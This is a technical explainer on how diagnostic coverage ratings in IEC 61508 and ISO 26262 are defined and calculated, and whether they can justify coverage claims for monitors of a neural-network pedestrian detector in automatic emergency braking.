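# Diagnostic coverage ratings in IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 and their use for monitors of machine-learning components

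## Diagnostic coverage and what it is used for

Diagnostic coverage is the share of an electronic element's dangerous failure rate that its diagnostics detect. The measure comes from functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with hazards from malfunctioning control and protection systems. Two international standards use it. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, and ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization, adapts it to road vehicles. Both contain tables that rate common diagnostic techniques as giving low (60 per cent), medium (90 per cent) or high (99 per cent) coverage.

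Engineers now encounter these ratings when they design monitors for machine-learning components, which the tables do not mention. Suppose a team is developing automatic emergency braking for a car. A neural network finds pedestrians in the camera image, and a monitor checks the network while the car drives and can trigger a safe reaction. The monitor looks much like a technique with a high rating, and the team would like to enter 99 per cent for diagnostic coverage in its safety calculation. Whether it may do so depends on what the 99 per cent is a percentage of.

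### Integrity levels and kinds of failure

IEC 61508 assumes that risk never falls to zero. As Ladkin (2008) describes in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, developers add safety functions where the risk from a piece of equipment is too high, and each function has a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For a function that works continuously or is needed often, SIL 1 means between one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours and one per million hours. Each higher level divides the permitted rate by ten, and the scale stops at one dangerous failure per billion hours. The definitions part of the standard, which the Slovenian standards institute SIST (2011) adopted unchanged, explains this limit as the best that relatively complex systems can achieve at present.

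Car makers use automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A, the least stringent, to D. They derive the level from the severity of the possible harm, how often the car is in a situation where the harm could occur, and how well the people involved could avoid it. An ASIL is therefore a grade of stringency, whereas the safety integrity levels in IEC 61508 are bands of failure rates, so the two scales do not convert directly.

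Both standards divide failures into random and systematic ones. A random hardware failure occurs at an unpredictable time because of physical degradation or disturbance, as when a memory cell in the image processor sticks at zero. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* adds that such failures follow a probability distribution, so engineers can give them a rate. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a fault in specification, design or manufacture. If a programmer has swapped two image coordinates, the detector fails every time the faulty line runs, and so does a second copy of the same program. The IEC acknowledges that the probability of systematic failures can't in general be quantified. It instead sets requirements for how developers specify, design and test the system, and lets them claim the target failure rate if they have met all of those requirements.

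Diagnostic coverage applies to random failures rather than systematic ones. It is a fraction of a failure rate, so it cannot be calculated without one.

### The fraction

Engineers write the dangerous failure rate of an element as λ_D and split it into a part that the diagnostics detect, λ_DD, and a part that they miss, λ_DU. Diagnostic coverage is then

DC = λ_DD / λ_D, where λ_D = λ_DD + λ_DU.

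The sensor maker SICK defines it as the same ratio in *Diagnostic coverage*. The ratio weights each failure mode, or way an element can fail, by how often it occurs. If an element has ten failure modes, and nine occur 5 times per billion hours each while the tenth occurs 55 times, a test that catches only the first nine has a coverage of 45 per cent.

The IEC and ISO define diagnostic coverage slightly differently. Schneider Electric, under *diagnostic coverage*, reproduces an IEC definition: the "fractional decrease in the probability of dangerous hardware failures" that automatic diagnostic tests produce. In the vocabulary part of ISO 26262, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), coverage is the percentage of a hardware element's failure rate that the safety mechanism has "detected or controlled". Under this definition, a mechanism also counts if it neutralises a fault without reporting it, as when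 a memory code corrects a flipped bit. ISO also lets engineers state coverage for a single failure mode, which is convenient, but 99 per cent coverage of "output stuck at one value" may account for only a small part of the element's possible failures.

Detection must also come in time. Suppose the braking function can tolerate a faulty detector for 300 milliseconds. A memory test that takes a second to work through the chip gets no credit, even though it will eventually find the stuck cell. The first edition of the hardware part of ISO 26262 (ISO, 2011) required that, for a fault that can occur at any moment, the test interval plus the reaction time fit within the time that the system can tolerate the fault. Under the current edition (ISO, 2018), a mechanism that is too slow also cannot count toward the hardware metrics.

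Suppose the electronics of the pedestrian detector have 100 dangerous failures per billion hours. Low coverage leaves 40 of them undetected, medium coverage leaves 10 and high coverage leaves 1. If a million cars each drive 400 hours a year, the fleet has about 40 dangerous failures a year from these electronics. Each year, the diagnostics would miss about 16 of them at low coverage, 4 at medium coverage and 0.4 at high coverage, or one every two and a half years. The step from medium to high coverage is smaller in percentage points than the step from low to medium, but it removes nine tenths of the remaining undetected failures.

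### What the number buys in IEC 61508

A lower undetected rate helps directly, because the undetected failures go into the sum that the designer compares with the SIL target. But coverage also enters through the safe failure fraction, which is the share of all failures that are either harmless or detected:

SFF = (λ_S + λ_DD) / (λ_S + λ_DD + λ_DU),

where λ_S is the rate of safe failures, those that do not endanger the safety function. If the detector's electronics had no safe failures at all, the safe failure fraction would equal the diagnostic coverage.

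The IEC uses this fraction to cap the SIL that a design may claim. It distinguishes simple elements, whose failure modes and behaviour under fault engineers know completely, from complex ones, and any computer that runs a neural network is complex. For complex elements the caps are these:

| Safe failure fraction | Highest SIL without redundancy | Highest SIL if the design tolerates one hardware fault |
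|---|---|---|
| below 60% | no claim | SIL 1 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |

The thresholds are the same figures as the ratings. A detector with no safe failures can claim up to SIL 2 with medium coverage and up to SIL 3 with high coverage. The alternative way to reach SIL 3 is to add a second hardware channel, with its own processor, power supply and cost, so a designer has good reason to prefer a higher coverage rating. In *Diagnostics on your Diagnostics*, the chip maker Analog Devices says that going from no SIL claim to SIL 3 represents a thousandfold reduction in risk, provided the designer has also met all the other requirements.

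The cap applies separately from the limits on failure rate. At 60 per cent coverage, the example leaves 40 undetected dangerous failures per billion hours, which is within the SIL 3 band, but the cap still limits the single-channel design to SIL 1. Engineers usually explain the cap as a guard against designs that look safe only because someone assumed very low failure rates.

Safe failures lower the diagnostic coverage needed to reach a given safe failure fraction. If the detector's electronics have another 100 failures per billion hours that are harmless, the fraction at medium coverage rises from 90 to 95 per cent, which is still SIL 2. The fraction now reaches 99 per cent at 98 per cent coverage, which is just below the high rating. IEC 61508 also has a second route that uses failure data from the field instead of the safe failure fraction, but it still requires at least 60 per cent coverage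 for a complex element.

All this assumes that the diagnostics themselves work. If they fail silently, the detector in the example goes from 1 undetected dangerous failure per billion hours back to 100. According to Analog Devices, the second edition of IEC 61508, published in 2010 and still current, gives only limited guidance on this. IEC (2026) closed voting on the hardware part of the third edition on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association, in *Standards Development*, expects the new edition in early 2027. CENELEC's draft, *prEN IEC 61508-2:2025* (2025), keeps the tables of maximum SILs and of diagnostic techniques, and adds requirements for diagnostic functions.

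### What it buys in ISO 26262

The automotive counterpart of the safe failure fraction is the single-point fault metric. A single-point fault is one that no safety mechanism covers and that leads directly to the violation of a safety goal, such as "the car shall not fail to brake for a pedestrian". A residual fault is the part that slips past a mechanism which does exist. With λ_SPF and λ_RF for their rates, and λ for the total failure rate of each safety-related hardware element,

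single-point fault metric = 1 − Σ(λ_SPF + λ_RF) / Σλ.

Verification Academy, in *Measuring ISO 26262 Metrics of Analog Circuitry in ICs*, describes the result as the percentage of possible single defects, weighted by likelihood, that the circuit can tolerate. *ISO 26262 Fault Metrics Intro* notes that this measure resembles the safe failure fraction, except that it also counts faults as tolerable if they do harm only in combination with another fault. ISO therefore has a companion latent-fault metric for faults, typically failed diagnostics, that stay undiscovered until a second fault occurs.

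ISO 26262 sets targets for the single-point fault metric of at least 90 per cent for ASIL B, 97 per cent for ASIL C and 99 per cent for ASIL D. The ASIL B target is a recommendation, and ASIL A has no target. If the detector's electronics were the only hardware involved and had no safe faults, medium coverage would only just meet the ASIL B target and high coverage would meet the ASIL D target, but no coverage rating corresponds to the 97 per cent target for ASIL C.

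Engineers calculate the safe failure fraction for each element, but they calculate this metric across all the safety-related hardware behind a safety goal, so strong elements can partly offset a weak one. Suppose the detector has 100 failures per billion hours and the brake controller and wiring have another 300, all 400 could violate the safety goal, and diagnostics cover 99 per cent of the 300. If the detector's coverage is rated medium, 10 of its failures and 3 of the others remain, so the metric is 96.75 per cent, which meets the target for ASIL B but falls just short of the one for ASIL C. Changing only that rating to high leaves 4 failures in total and raises the metric to 99 per cent, which meets the ASIL D target for the whole braking system.

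One of the two methods that ISO 26262 offers for judging the remaining risk also limits the absolute rate. It requires that random hardware failures in an ASIL D system cause fewer than 10 safety-goal violations per billion hours. At medium coverage, the detector alone reaches that limit.

Engineers usually do these calculations in a failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA), a worksheet that lists each hardware part with its failure modes, their rates and the coverage claimed for each. The team's "99 per cent" would go in this worksheet. Infineon states in *AURIX™ MCU* that the analysis covers only hardware, since it concerns the effects of random hardware faults.

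### The pedestrian detector and its monitors

The network in the braking system is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data and not from rules that someone wrote down. Suppose it receives twenty images a second and returns a box around each pedestrian it finds, with a confidence between 0 and 1. The 100 dangerous failures per billion hours are failures of the processor and memory on which it runs. The network can also miss a man in a dark coat at dusk while the hardware and the code work as built. It is far from obvious that a hazardous wrong prediction of this kind counts as a failure here, because both definitions of coverage concern hardware.

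Wrong predictions are nevertheless a major reason for adding a monitor, and the team could build one in several ways. A plausibility check tests the output against fixed limits, physical laws, earlier outputs or another signal. If a box jumps five metres along the pavement between two images, the pedestrian would have to be running at 100 metres per second, so the check rejects the output. The team could also use redundant networks, training a second network for the same task and comparing the two sets of boxes, or training a third and taking a vote. This method responds to disagreement, such as when one network detects a pedestrian by the kerb and the other detects an empty road. An output monitor instead uses the output, its confidence or the network's internal state to estimate whether a prediction is trustworthy. It might reject boxes with a confidence below 0.4, or raise an alarm when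 fog makes the network's internal signals unlike any that occurred in training.

The same monitors may also catch some hardware failures. A stuck memory cell or a badly trained network can make a bounding box jump across the road, and a plausibility check reacts to both in the same way. A team could therefore inject faults into the memory, find that the check catches 99 per cent of the dangerous ones, and have good evidence for its hardware calculation. That result would not show how many of the pedestrians the network overlooks would be caught by the check.

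## What a low, medium or high rating says

To justify 99 per cent in its worksheet, the braking team would first look for its monitor in the tables in Annex A of IEC 61508-2 and Annex D of ISO 26262-5, the hardware parts of the two standards. A typical row contains a technique, its rating and a short note on what the rating depends on. The ratings stand for the same percentages in both standards, but their status differs.

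### A ceiling and a starting point

Annex A of IEC 61508-2 is normative, so anyone who claims compliance with the standard has to follow it. The final draft of the first edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1999), lists the annex's ratings under the heading "maximum diagnostic coverage considered achievable", so each rating is an upper limit. A high rating for a comparator allows a team to claim 99 per cent coverage if its own analysis supports that figure, but if the analysis gives 70 per cent, the team has to enter 70.

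The ratings do not replace the coverage calculation, which the IEC sets out in a separate annex that is also normative. The IEC adds that a designer who claims high coverage should use at least one high-rated technique from each technique table. Separate tables cover processors, memory, data paths, power supplies and clocks, among others. On a literal reading, a comparator on the detector's final output is therefore not enough to support a claim of 99 per cent coverage for the whole computer.

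The automation company Omron explains in *Is It Necessary To Choose Techniques And Measures From Those Recommended...* that developers must deal with the faults the IEC lists in the first table of the annex, but that the tables of techniques are "just one set of possibilities" for doing so. A team could therefore comply without using any of the listed techniques.

Annex D of ISO 26262-5 is informative, which means it gives guidance but sets no requirements. Its ratings are for "typical" coverage. ISO calls the tables a starting point and expects the team to justify the coverage it finally claims. The justification can be an analytical argument or a fault-injection experiment, in which engineers cause faults on purpose and count how many the mechanism detects. The resulting figure can be lower or higher than the rating, up to 100 per cent. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 both allow techniques that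 are not in their tables if there is evidence for the claimed coverage.

According to ISO 26262, the coverage in a real product may differ from the typical value because developers implement the same mechanism in different ways and run it at different intervals, and because some failure modes are more common in one hardware technology than in another. A rating is therefore an estimate for a sound implementation on ordinary hardware. Under either standard, a team needs to do more than cite the table row to justify its coverage claim.

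The IEC published the second and current edition of its tables under the same title in 2010. This edition dropped the table for ventilation and heating, renumbered the tables that followed, and added the words "random hardware failures" to the title of the fault list. The IEC still listed the third edition as in development on 15 November 2026, two days after voting on it closed.

The draft that the IEC circulated in February 2025 keeps the 2010 titles of the fourteen tables of faults and techniques and moves the material on semiconductors to a new Part 2-1. It also adds requirements for diagnostic functions and an annex on common-cause failures, in which one event disables several channels at once. Both additions matter for monitors, since a monitor is a diagnostic function and often shares a camera or a processor with the component it checks. The IEC marked the draft as unsuitable for reference,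 so a team that plans to certify a product under the new edition will have to look up the individual ratings once it is published.

### Coverage of which faults

A rating applies to a technique used with a particular kind of hardware. For example, a watchdog with a time window is a separate timer that the program must reset neither too early nor too late. In its 1999 draft, the IEC rates this watchdog medium for detecting a program that runs out of sequence and high for detecting a faulty clock, which has fewer ways to go wrong.

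The IEC defines these ways in its fault list, which grows longer with each level of coverage. Three of its entries, slightly simplified, are these:

| Hardware | Low (60%) | Medium (90%) | High (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | output stuck at one value | also open circuits, short circuits, drift and oscillation | same faults as for medium |
| Working memory (RAM) | data or address lines stuck at one value | also open and short circuits, and bits flipped by disturbances in large memory chips | also cells that disturb one another, and access to no cell, the wrong cell or several cells |
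| Execution of instructions in a processor | wrong decoding or no execution | wrong decoding or wrong execution | no definite failure assumption |

A designer who claims 90 per cent for a RAM chip must consider more kinds of fault than one who claims 60 per cent. For sensors the list of faults is the same at medium and high, so the extra nine percentage points must come from detecting those faults more reliably. The last cell of the table is the most demanding, because at the high level the designer may no longer assume that the processor executes instructions wrongly only in certain ways. The techniques that the IEC rates high for processors (comparators, voters, reciprocal comparison and specially coded calculations) fit this requirement, since they all check the results of a calculation and do not search for particular defects. Self-tests with stored patterns get only low or medium ratings.

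ISO goes about it differently. Its first table lists typical failure modes for each kind of hardware, and the coverage of the element is a weighted average over them. For an element with three failure modes x, y and z,

K = X·Kx + Y·Ky + Z·Kz, where X + Y + Z = 100%.

X, Y and Z are the shares of the element's failures that belong to each failure mode, and Kx, Ky and Kz are the fractions of each mode's failures that the mechanism detects.

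For sensors, the typical failure modes are readings outside the valid range, offsets, readings stuck at a value within the range, and oscillations. In one distance sensor, these might account for 60, 15, 20 and 5 per cent of failures, respectively. A check of the valid range catches all failures of the first kind and none of the others, so K = 0.60 × 100% = 60%, which matches the low rating that ISO gives this check. In another sensor, only a fifth of the failures might push the reading out of range. The same check would cover 20 per cent of that sensor's failures, but its rating would still be low.

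For data links, ISO rates a checksum, a message counter and a time limit medium individually but high in combination. It lists nine ways for a message to go wrong, including corruption, loss, delay and unintended repetition. A checksum reveals a corrupted message, but the receiver needs a counter in each message and a time limit for the next one to detect that a message is missing or has arrived twice. ISO also notes that no checksum can achieve high coverage of the link by itself, however good it is at finding corrupted data.

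The lists of failure modes are much shorter for the hardware that most resembles a complete perception system. For processors, this ISO annex lists only "incorrect output" and refers to the semiconductor part of the standard for more detail. For complete electronic systems, it lists none and calls for a detailed analysis. Yet the table for complete electronic systems gives high ratings to the comparator and the majority voter, the two techniques closest to redundant networks. The team has to list the failures that the 99 per cent covers before it can use that figure.

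### The rows that a monitor resembles

The table below lists the rows that a monitor designer is most likely to consult. The IEC ratings come from the 1999 draft. The IEC revised the annex in 2010, so a team should take its worksheet values from the edition its assessor will use.

| Technique | ISO rating | IEC rating (1999) | Main condition or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-line monitoring | low for electronic systems, sensors and actuators; high for electrical elements | low in low-demand mode; medium in high-demand or continuous mode | depends on how well the system detects the failure |
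| Comparator | high | high | quality of the comparison; for some hardware the IEC adds that failures must be mostly in a safe direction |
| Majority voter | high | high | quality of the voting |
| Software diversified redundancy on one processor | high | no row | quality of the diversification; common-mode failures reduce coverage |
| Monitored outputs | high | high | only if the data change within the test interval |
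| Input comparison or voting | high | high | only if the data change within the test interval |
| Sensor valid range | low | no row | detects short circuits to ground or power and some open circuits |
| Sensor rationality check | medium | no row | compares sensors that measure different quantities |
| Sensor correlation | high | high, as "reference sensor" | detects failures within the valid range |
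| Actuator monitoring (coherence control) | high | high | depends on how well the system detects the failure |

On-line monitoring means watching how the system behaves in normal operation. In ISO's example, a switch that doesn't change state when expected indicates a failure. The IEC rating depends on how often the safety function has to act. The testing company Intertek summarises the three modes in *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026). In low-demand mode, the function has to act at most once a year, and in high-demand mode, more often. In continuous mode, it keeps the equipment safe as part of its normal operation. An emergency shutdown valve may stand still for years, which leaves very little behaviour to watch. The IEC notes that coverage from on-line monitoring is generally low or absent in such systems.

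The choice of row can affect the rating more than the design of the monitor does. The plausibility check that rejects a pedestrian whose detected position jumps five metres between two images could count as a kind of range check, which has a low rating. If the check also uses the distance from a radar, it looks more like a sensor rationality check, which has a medium rating.

The monitor could arguably even be rated high as software diversified redundancy, in which a second piece of software verifies the calculation of the first. According to ISO, the second path may be "as simple as a magnitude or rate-limit check", and a limit on how fast a box may move is a rate-limit check. On paper, forty times as many hardware failures would go undetected under the low rating as under the high one. But a rate limit misses every wrong value that changes slowly enough, so the team would probably struggle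 to justify the high figure even for processor failures.

Chip makers face the same ambiguity. Microchip's *Safety Mechanisms Grouped by Technique References* matches a timing chip's functions to rows in ISO 26262's tables. It lists regular sensing of an output pin's state as on-line monitoring, with low coverage. It lists the use of such a pin to follow an internal status signal, such as the alarm for a clock that has lost its reference, as monitored outputs, with high coverage. The two uses may well deserve different ratings, but they involve the same kind of pin, and the document gives no measurement for either.

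The standards also rate some techniques differently. A software self-test with a limited number of patterns is rated low in the 1999 IEC draft and medium in ISO 26262. Sending a message several times is rated high in the IEC draft and medium in ISO 26262. ISO 26262 rates a parity bit on a data link as low, which corresponds to 60 per cent, although the standard states that the parity bit detects 50 per cent of all possible bit failures. The 60 per cent could still be right, since a parity bit detects all single-bit failures and these may be more common than the others. However, the ratings look more like expert judgements rounded to one of three values than like measurements.

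### Changing data, thresholds and shared faults

ISO uses a high value in its worked example. A valve must not stay closed for more than 200 milliseconds while the car is travelling above 100 kilometres per hour. The controller compares readings from two wheel-speed sensors and opens the valve if they disagree. ISO assumes that this comparison detects 99 per cent of sensor failures and counts the remaining 1 per cent as residual faults. For the controller, which has no internal redundancy, ISO assumes 90 per cent coverage from self-tests and an external watchdog.

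The 99 per cent is plausible because the wheel-speed sensors meet the conditions in the notes, including the one about changing data. Their signals change constantly while the car is moving, so a frozen sensor soon disagrees with the other. Two pedestrian detectors on an empty road, however, both report nothing for minutes at a time. If one freezes, its output still matches that of the working detector, and the comparison cannot reveal the failure until somebody steps off the kerb.

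The quality of a comparison depends largely on its threshold. For two similar sensors, ISO 26262 derives the threshold from the tolerance of the converter that digitises the signals and from the variation between electrical parts. It also advises reading both sensors as close to simultaneously as possible, because a changing signal would otherwise cause false alarms. An engineer can find the tolerances in data sheets and calculate how far two healthy sensors may differ, and any larger difference indicates a fault.

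Comparison fails when one fault affects both sides in the same way. ISO 26262 describes two sensors that measure the same quantity, with one voltage rising as the other falls. If their wires touch, both sensors may deliver a voltage at which their readings agree. A faulty converter shared by both sensors can also corrupt both readings in the same way. The standard shows an alternative design in which the second sensor's voltage rises half as steeply as the first's. According to its notes, common-mode failures can also reduce coverage for processors and duplicated data links.

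None of the ratings takes timing into account. ISO 26262 therefore distinguishes the generic coverage in its tables from the specific coverage that a mechanism achieves in a given product. The specific coverage is much lower than the generic coverage if the test runs too rarely.

### Why a memory test can have a generic rating

A committee can reasonably rate some techniques without having seen the product. Memory tests are an example, because nearly all faults in a RAM chip are of a few known kinds. The chip is a regular grid of cells that hold ones and zeros, with address lines that select a cell. Cells and lines can stick at one value, break or touch each other. Writing to one cell can disturb another, and an address can select the wrong cell or several cells. A passing disturbance can also flip a bit without damaging anything.

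The IEC rates a checkerboard test low, a "walk-path" test medium and a "galpat" test high. In a checkerboard test, the processor fills the memory with alternating ones and zeros, reads them back, and repeats this with the pattern reversed. Every cell has to hold both values, so the test exposes stuck cells. In a walk-path test, the processor fills the memory with a single value, inverts one cell and reads all the others to see whether any has changed. It then restores the cell and moves on to the next. This also exposes many cases in which two cells are connected or one address selects both. Galpat works the same way, except that the processor rereads the inverted cell after each of the others, so it can also find cells that disturb each other when accesses alternate quickly between them. The higher-rated tests therefore find more of the faults that the IEC lists for the higher levels of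 coverage.

In this case, the rating can carry over from one product to another for several reasons. The correct answer is always known, because a cell that has received a one must return a one. The test does not depend on whether the memory holds camera images or brake pressures. Memory chips from different makers consist of similar cells, and engineers can simulate each fault on the list and count how many the test finds. The failures also have a rate. The definition of diagnostic coverage in the IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023) applies if the individual components have constant failure rates, which engineers commonly assume for electronic parts during their useful life.

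A memory test's coverage rating does not measure how long the test takes. A walk-path test needs about two reads for every pair of cells, counting both background values. If each read takes 10 nanoseconds, testing a thousand words takes about 20 milliseconds, but testing a million takes about five and a half hours. Galpat takes about twice as long. A braking system that can tolerate a fault for only 300 milliseconds can't rely on either test while the car is driving, unless the memory is very small.

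Galpat also misses bits that a passing disturbance has flipped, because the test overwrites the cell and erases the error. For large memory chips, the IEC requires designers to consider flipped bits at both medium and high coverage. Galpat is rated high, but a team that uses it on such a chip cannot claim high coverage with it alone. The team also needs something like an error-correcting code, which stores extra bits with each word and uses them to detect changes.

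Dual-core lockstep more closely resembles redundant networks. Two processor cores on one chip run the same instructions, either simultaneously or with a fixed delay, and a circuit compares their results step by step. A mismatch usually leads to a reset. ISO gives this a high rating and calls it very effective against transient disturbances and failures in the arithmetic unit. The comparison needs no threshold, because two healthy cores running the same program on the same data produce identical bits. The main physical weakness is what the cores share, such as the clock, and ISO expects a good design to address it.

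According to ISO, lockstep by itself also provides no coverage of systematic errors. ISO says that designs pairing the main processor with a different type of processor have some protection against these errors, but that protection comes from the difference in hardware. The two cores in a lockstep pair repeat the same programming error. If both run the pedestrian network and it misses the man in the dark coat, their outputs match bit for bit, and neither has a box around him.

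## Whether a wrong prediction is a failure of the kind the tables rate

The high rating for lockstep concerns the processor, so a braking team that wants to claim 99 per cent for the network's own mistakes needs an argument that carries the figure over from the hardware to the predictions. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The monitor is an instance of a technique that the tables list.
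2. A wrong prediction is a failure of the element in the sense that the tables use.
3. Predictions go wrong in the ways that the rating assumed.
4. So the team may claim the rating for wrong predictions.

Whether premise 1 holds depends on the monitor. A limit on how fast a box may move fits a row in the tables better than an alarm for unfamiliar images does. The other two premises are mainly about the network, so the objections to them apply to almost any monitor the team could build.

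### A mistake that returns with the same image

If the team reruns the network on the saved image in which it missed the man, it will miss him again. It would also miss him in every other car with the same software.

In 2024, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions. The Bureau of Indian Standards published the same text as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report repeats the IEC 61508 definition of a systematic failure, under which only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures, the documentation or something similar can eliminate the failure.

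The missed pedestrian fits this definition well. Replacing the computer with one of the same type would fix a stuck memory cell, and restarting it would clear a flipped bit, but the network would still miss the pedestrian after either. Only different training data, a different network or a different camera would help, and those are design changes. Hardware failures also occur more or less independently in each car, whereas the whole fleet has the same network, so thousands of cars may encounter the same weakness within an hour on a foggy evening.

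In TR 5469, ISO and IEC extend the catalogue of measures against systematic failures to cover AI, because a learned component's behaviour comes more from data than from a specification. They also note that a complex environment, which nobody can define completely, brings a new type of uncertainty that current functional safety assessments do not cover. Wrong predictions may therefore not fit perfectly among systematic failures, but that does not make them random hardware failures.

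IEC 61508 has separate tables for systematic failures. The IEC holds that the probability of these failures cannot in general be quantified, so the tables grade measures against them by effectiveness. The grades are easy to confuse with the coverage ratings because both are in the same annex and use the words "low", "medium" and "high". Both sets of tables also include failure detection by on-line monitoring. In the coverage tables, "medium" means 90 per cent of a failure rate, whereas in the effectiveness tables it describes how thoroughly the developer has to apply the technique and has no percentage attached.

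The software part of IEC 61508 has no coverage ratings for software faults either. The 2025 draft of its third edition contains a normative guide to selecting techniques and an informative annex on properties for systematic capability. Systematic capability is a grade of confidence that an element is free enough of systematic faults for a given SIL. According to the IEC, the new edition also distinguishes more clearly between the SIL a function requires and the systematic capability an element has achieved.

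ISO 26262, which covers road vehicles, explicitly excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is broken. ISO kept this exclusion in a working draft of the next Part 9, on which comments closed on 3 March 2026.

ISO 21448, a companion standard on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has malfunctioned. ISO attributes these hazards to functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in the specification or limits in performance, such as a detector's inability to pick out dark clothing at dusk.

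ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, lists the "insufficient performance" and "malfunctioning behaviour" of AI separately in its scope. A car maker who classified a missed pedestrian as a hardware failure would therefore contradict ISO's distinction.

### Reasons to count wrong predictions as failures

Premise 2 still has some support. ISO describes the comparator as a means of detecting failures in independent "hardware or software", and the hardware part of the standard gives it a rating of 99 per cent. Software doesn't wear out, so its failures are systematic, and two different programs can expose each other's bugs. But ISO uses the rating in metrics that count only random hardware failures, and it says that lockstep, which is also a comparison, gives no coverage of systematic errors. The description supports using a comparator against software faults, but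 it gives no estimate of how many the comparator would find.

In *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components toward accordance with functional safety standards*, Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) describe a concept for redundant networks that explicitly treats an unintended output "like component failure". They present this treatment as a belief about what the standard could allow and do not derive it from the text. They note that the forerunner of ISO 21448 instead attributes such outputs to performance limitations. They also doubt that developers can bring the rate of false predictions down to the level of hardware failures, and their concept needs low rates.

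The better argument for premise 2 is statistical. The network's output for a given image is fixed, but nobody knows which images it will receive, so hazardous errors occur at unpredictable times and with some average frequency, much as hardware failures do. If the network overlooks one pedestrian in 10,000, and the car has one encounter an hour in which overlooking a pedestrian would be dangerous, the rate of dangerous errors is 10⁻⁴ per hour, and the coverage formula needs a rate of this kind.

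According to ISO/IEC TR 5469, extending the stochastic assumptions behind random hardware failures to the operating environment is a relatively novel approach that is relevant to AI. Testing cannot give a hard upper bound on the error rate, but it can give a confidence interval for that rate under a stated distribution of inputs, if the test data are similar enough to the inputs the system receives in use.

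The hourly error rate of a machine-learning component depends on where and when the car drives. If the component gets one in 10,000 dangerous encounters wrong, moving the car from a quiet suburb to a city centre with twenty such encounters an hour raises the rate to 2 × 10⁻³ per hour, although the product has not changed. If more of these encounters happen after dark, the figure of one in 10,000 changes as well. Hardware failure rates also depend on surroundings, such as temperature, so the difference is partly one of degree. But an engineer can specify a temperature range in one line, and nobody has a comparable description of everything that pedestrians wear, carry and do.

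Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, add that developers have only a statistical guarantee of the estimated error rate. Even a perfect estimate may differ from the error rate a car experiences, because the true rate is defined over infinitely many samples and the car encounters only finitely many. Safety-critical cases also tend to be rare in the data. As a partial remedy, ISO and IEC suggest in TR 5469 including rare but serious events more often, in proportion to their risk. This makes weaknesses easier to find, but the error frequency in such a test is no longer a rate per hour of ordinary driving, so developers would have to reweight the results before using them in a worksheet.

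Morikawa and Matsubara show what a calculation could look like. They borrow a formula from IEC TS 62998-1, a specification for sensors that protect people:

P > 1 − L / D

P is the probability that the output lies within a safe range, L is the permitted rate of dangerous failures per hour, and D is the number of times per hour that the system needs the output. For SIL 3, L is at most 10⁻⁷. If the system needs the output four times an hour, the probability that the output falls outside the safe range can be at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, the value Morikawa and Matsubara give for SIL 3.

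In their example, a network measures the distance to an object and its errors follow a normal distribution. A probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ then corresponds to errors of more than about 5.6 standard deviations, where the assumption of a normal distribution is weakest. A network that mistakes a person for a shadow fails to detect the person at all, and a curve fitted to small measurement errors cannot be used to estimate how often that happens.

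Even a sound estimate of how often the network errs would provide only the denominator of the coverage fraction. The team would still have to find out what share of those errors the monitor detects, and no committee has rated how well the techniques detect them.

A team that accepts premise 2 and claims the rating for wrong predictions, as failures in the sense of the tables, must also include their rate in λ_D by adding it to the hardware failures in its worksheet. If the team leaves that rate out, the 99 per cent applies only to the hardware.

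### Failure modes without a complete list

Even if an assessor accepts that wrong predictions are failures with a rate, diagnostic coverage still depends on how the element fails. Calculating coverage under either standard requires a list of faults or failure modes that can be completed.

Chips that run AI suffer the same random hardware failures as other chips, and for these TR 5469 refers readers to the fault models in IEC 61508-2 and ISO 26262-11. For machine learning itself, it names the data sets, the model, the learning process and the connection between the learning and safety life cycles as relevant to a fault model. These are places where a fault can originate. To find out how the output might then go wrong, it suggests using guide words, as in a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), where analysts take each output in turn and ask what "none", "more" or "late" would mean for it.

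Guide words would give the braking team a short list of failures: no box around a pedestrian, a box where nobody is standing, a box in the wrong place, and a box that comes too late. The entry "no box" covers many different cases, even though the list looks complete, like ISO's list of nine ways a message can go wrong. The pedestrian may be a man in a dark coat, a child half hidden by a parked car or a woman pushing a bicycle, and there are many cases the team has not thought of. A monitor may catch one of these and miss the rest, whereas all cells stuck at zero give the same result in a memory test.

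This is difficult partly because developers have no full specification from which to derive the deviations. According to ISO/IEC TR 5469, the choice of training data takes the place of a specification, so developers cannot trace a particular behaviour to a particular requirement. Its example is a safety goal of detecting all pedestrians on the road, for which someone would have to define every case, including a person in a wheelchair. Salay and colleagues discuss the possibility that recognising a pedestrian is inherently impossible to specify, because people form such categories partly from examples.

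The same authors nevertheless give the best argument for premise 3. They distinguish many kinds of fault peculiar to machine learning, such as those in the network's layout, the learning algorithm or the training set. A neuron that changes its connections at random while the network is running is not one of them, because the cause is an ordinary fault in the underlying software. But they argue that the faults peculiar to machine learning can only raise the error rate. The component then has only one type of failure, an incorrect output for some input, and most ordinary software fails in the same way. They conclude that developers can apply the failure analysis in ISO 26262 as it stands.

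ISO's table for processors gives this argument some support, since the only failure mode it lists is "incorrect output". At the high coverage level, the IEC likewise makes no definite assumption about how a processor executes instructions wrongly. If a comparator can be rated at 99 per cent for a processor without a list of failure modes, it might seem that a network's monitor can be rated the same way.

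However, the comparator gets its rating because a second, healthy core supplies the right answer. A monitor for wrong predictions has no source of right answers. If it had one, the team could use that source in place of the network. Also, with a single failure mode, ISO's weighted average reduces to K = 100% × K₁, where K₁ is the quantity the team set out to find, the share of incorrect outputs that the monitor detects.

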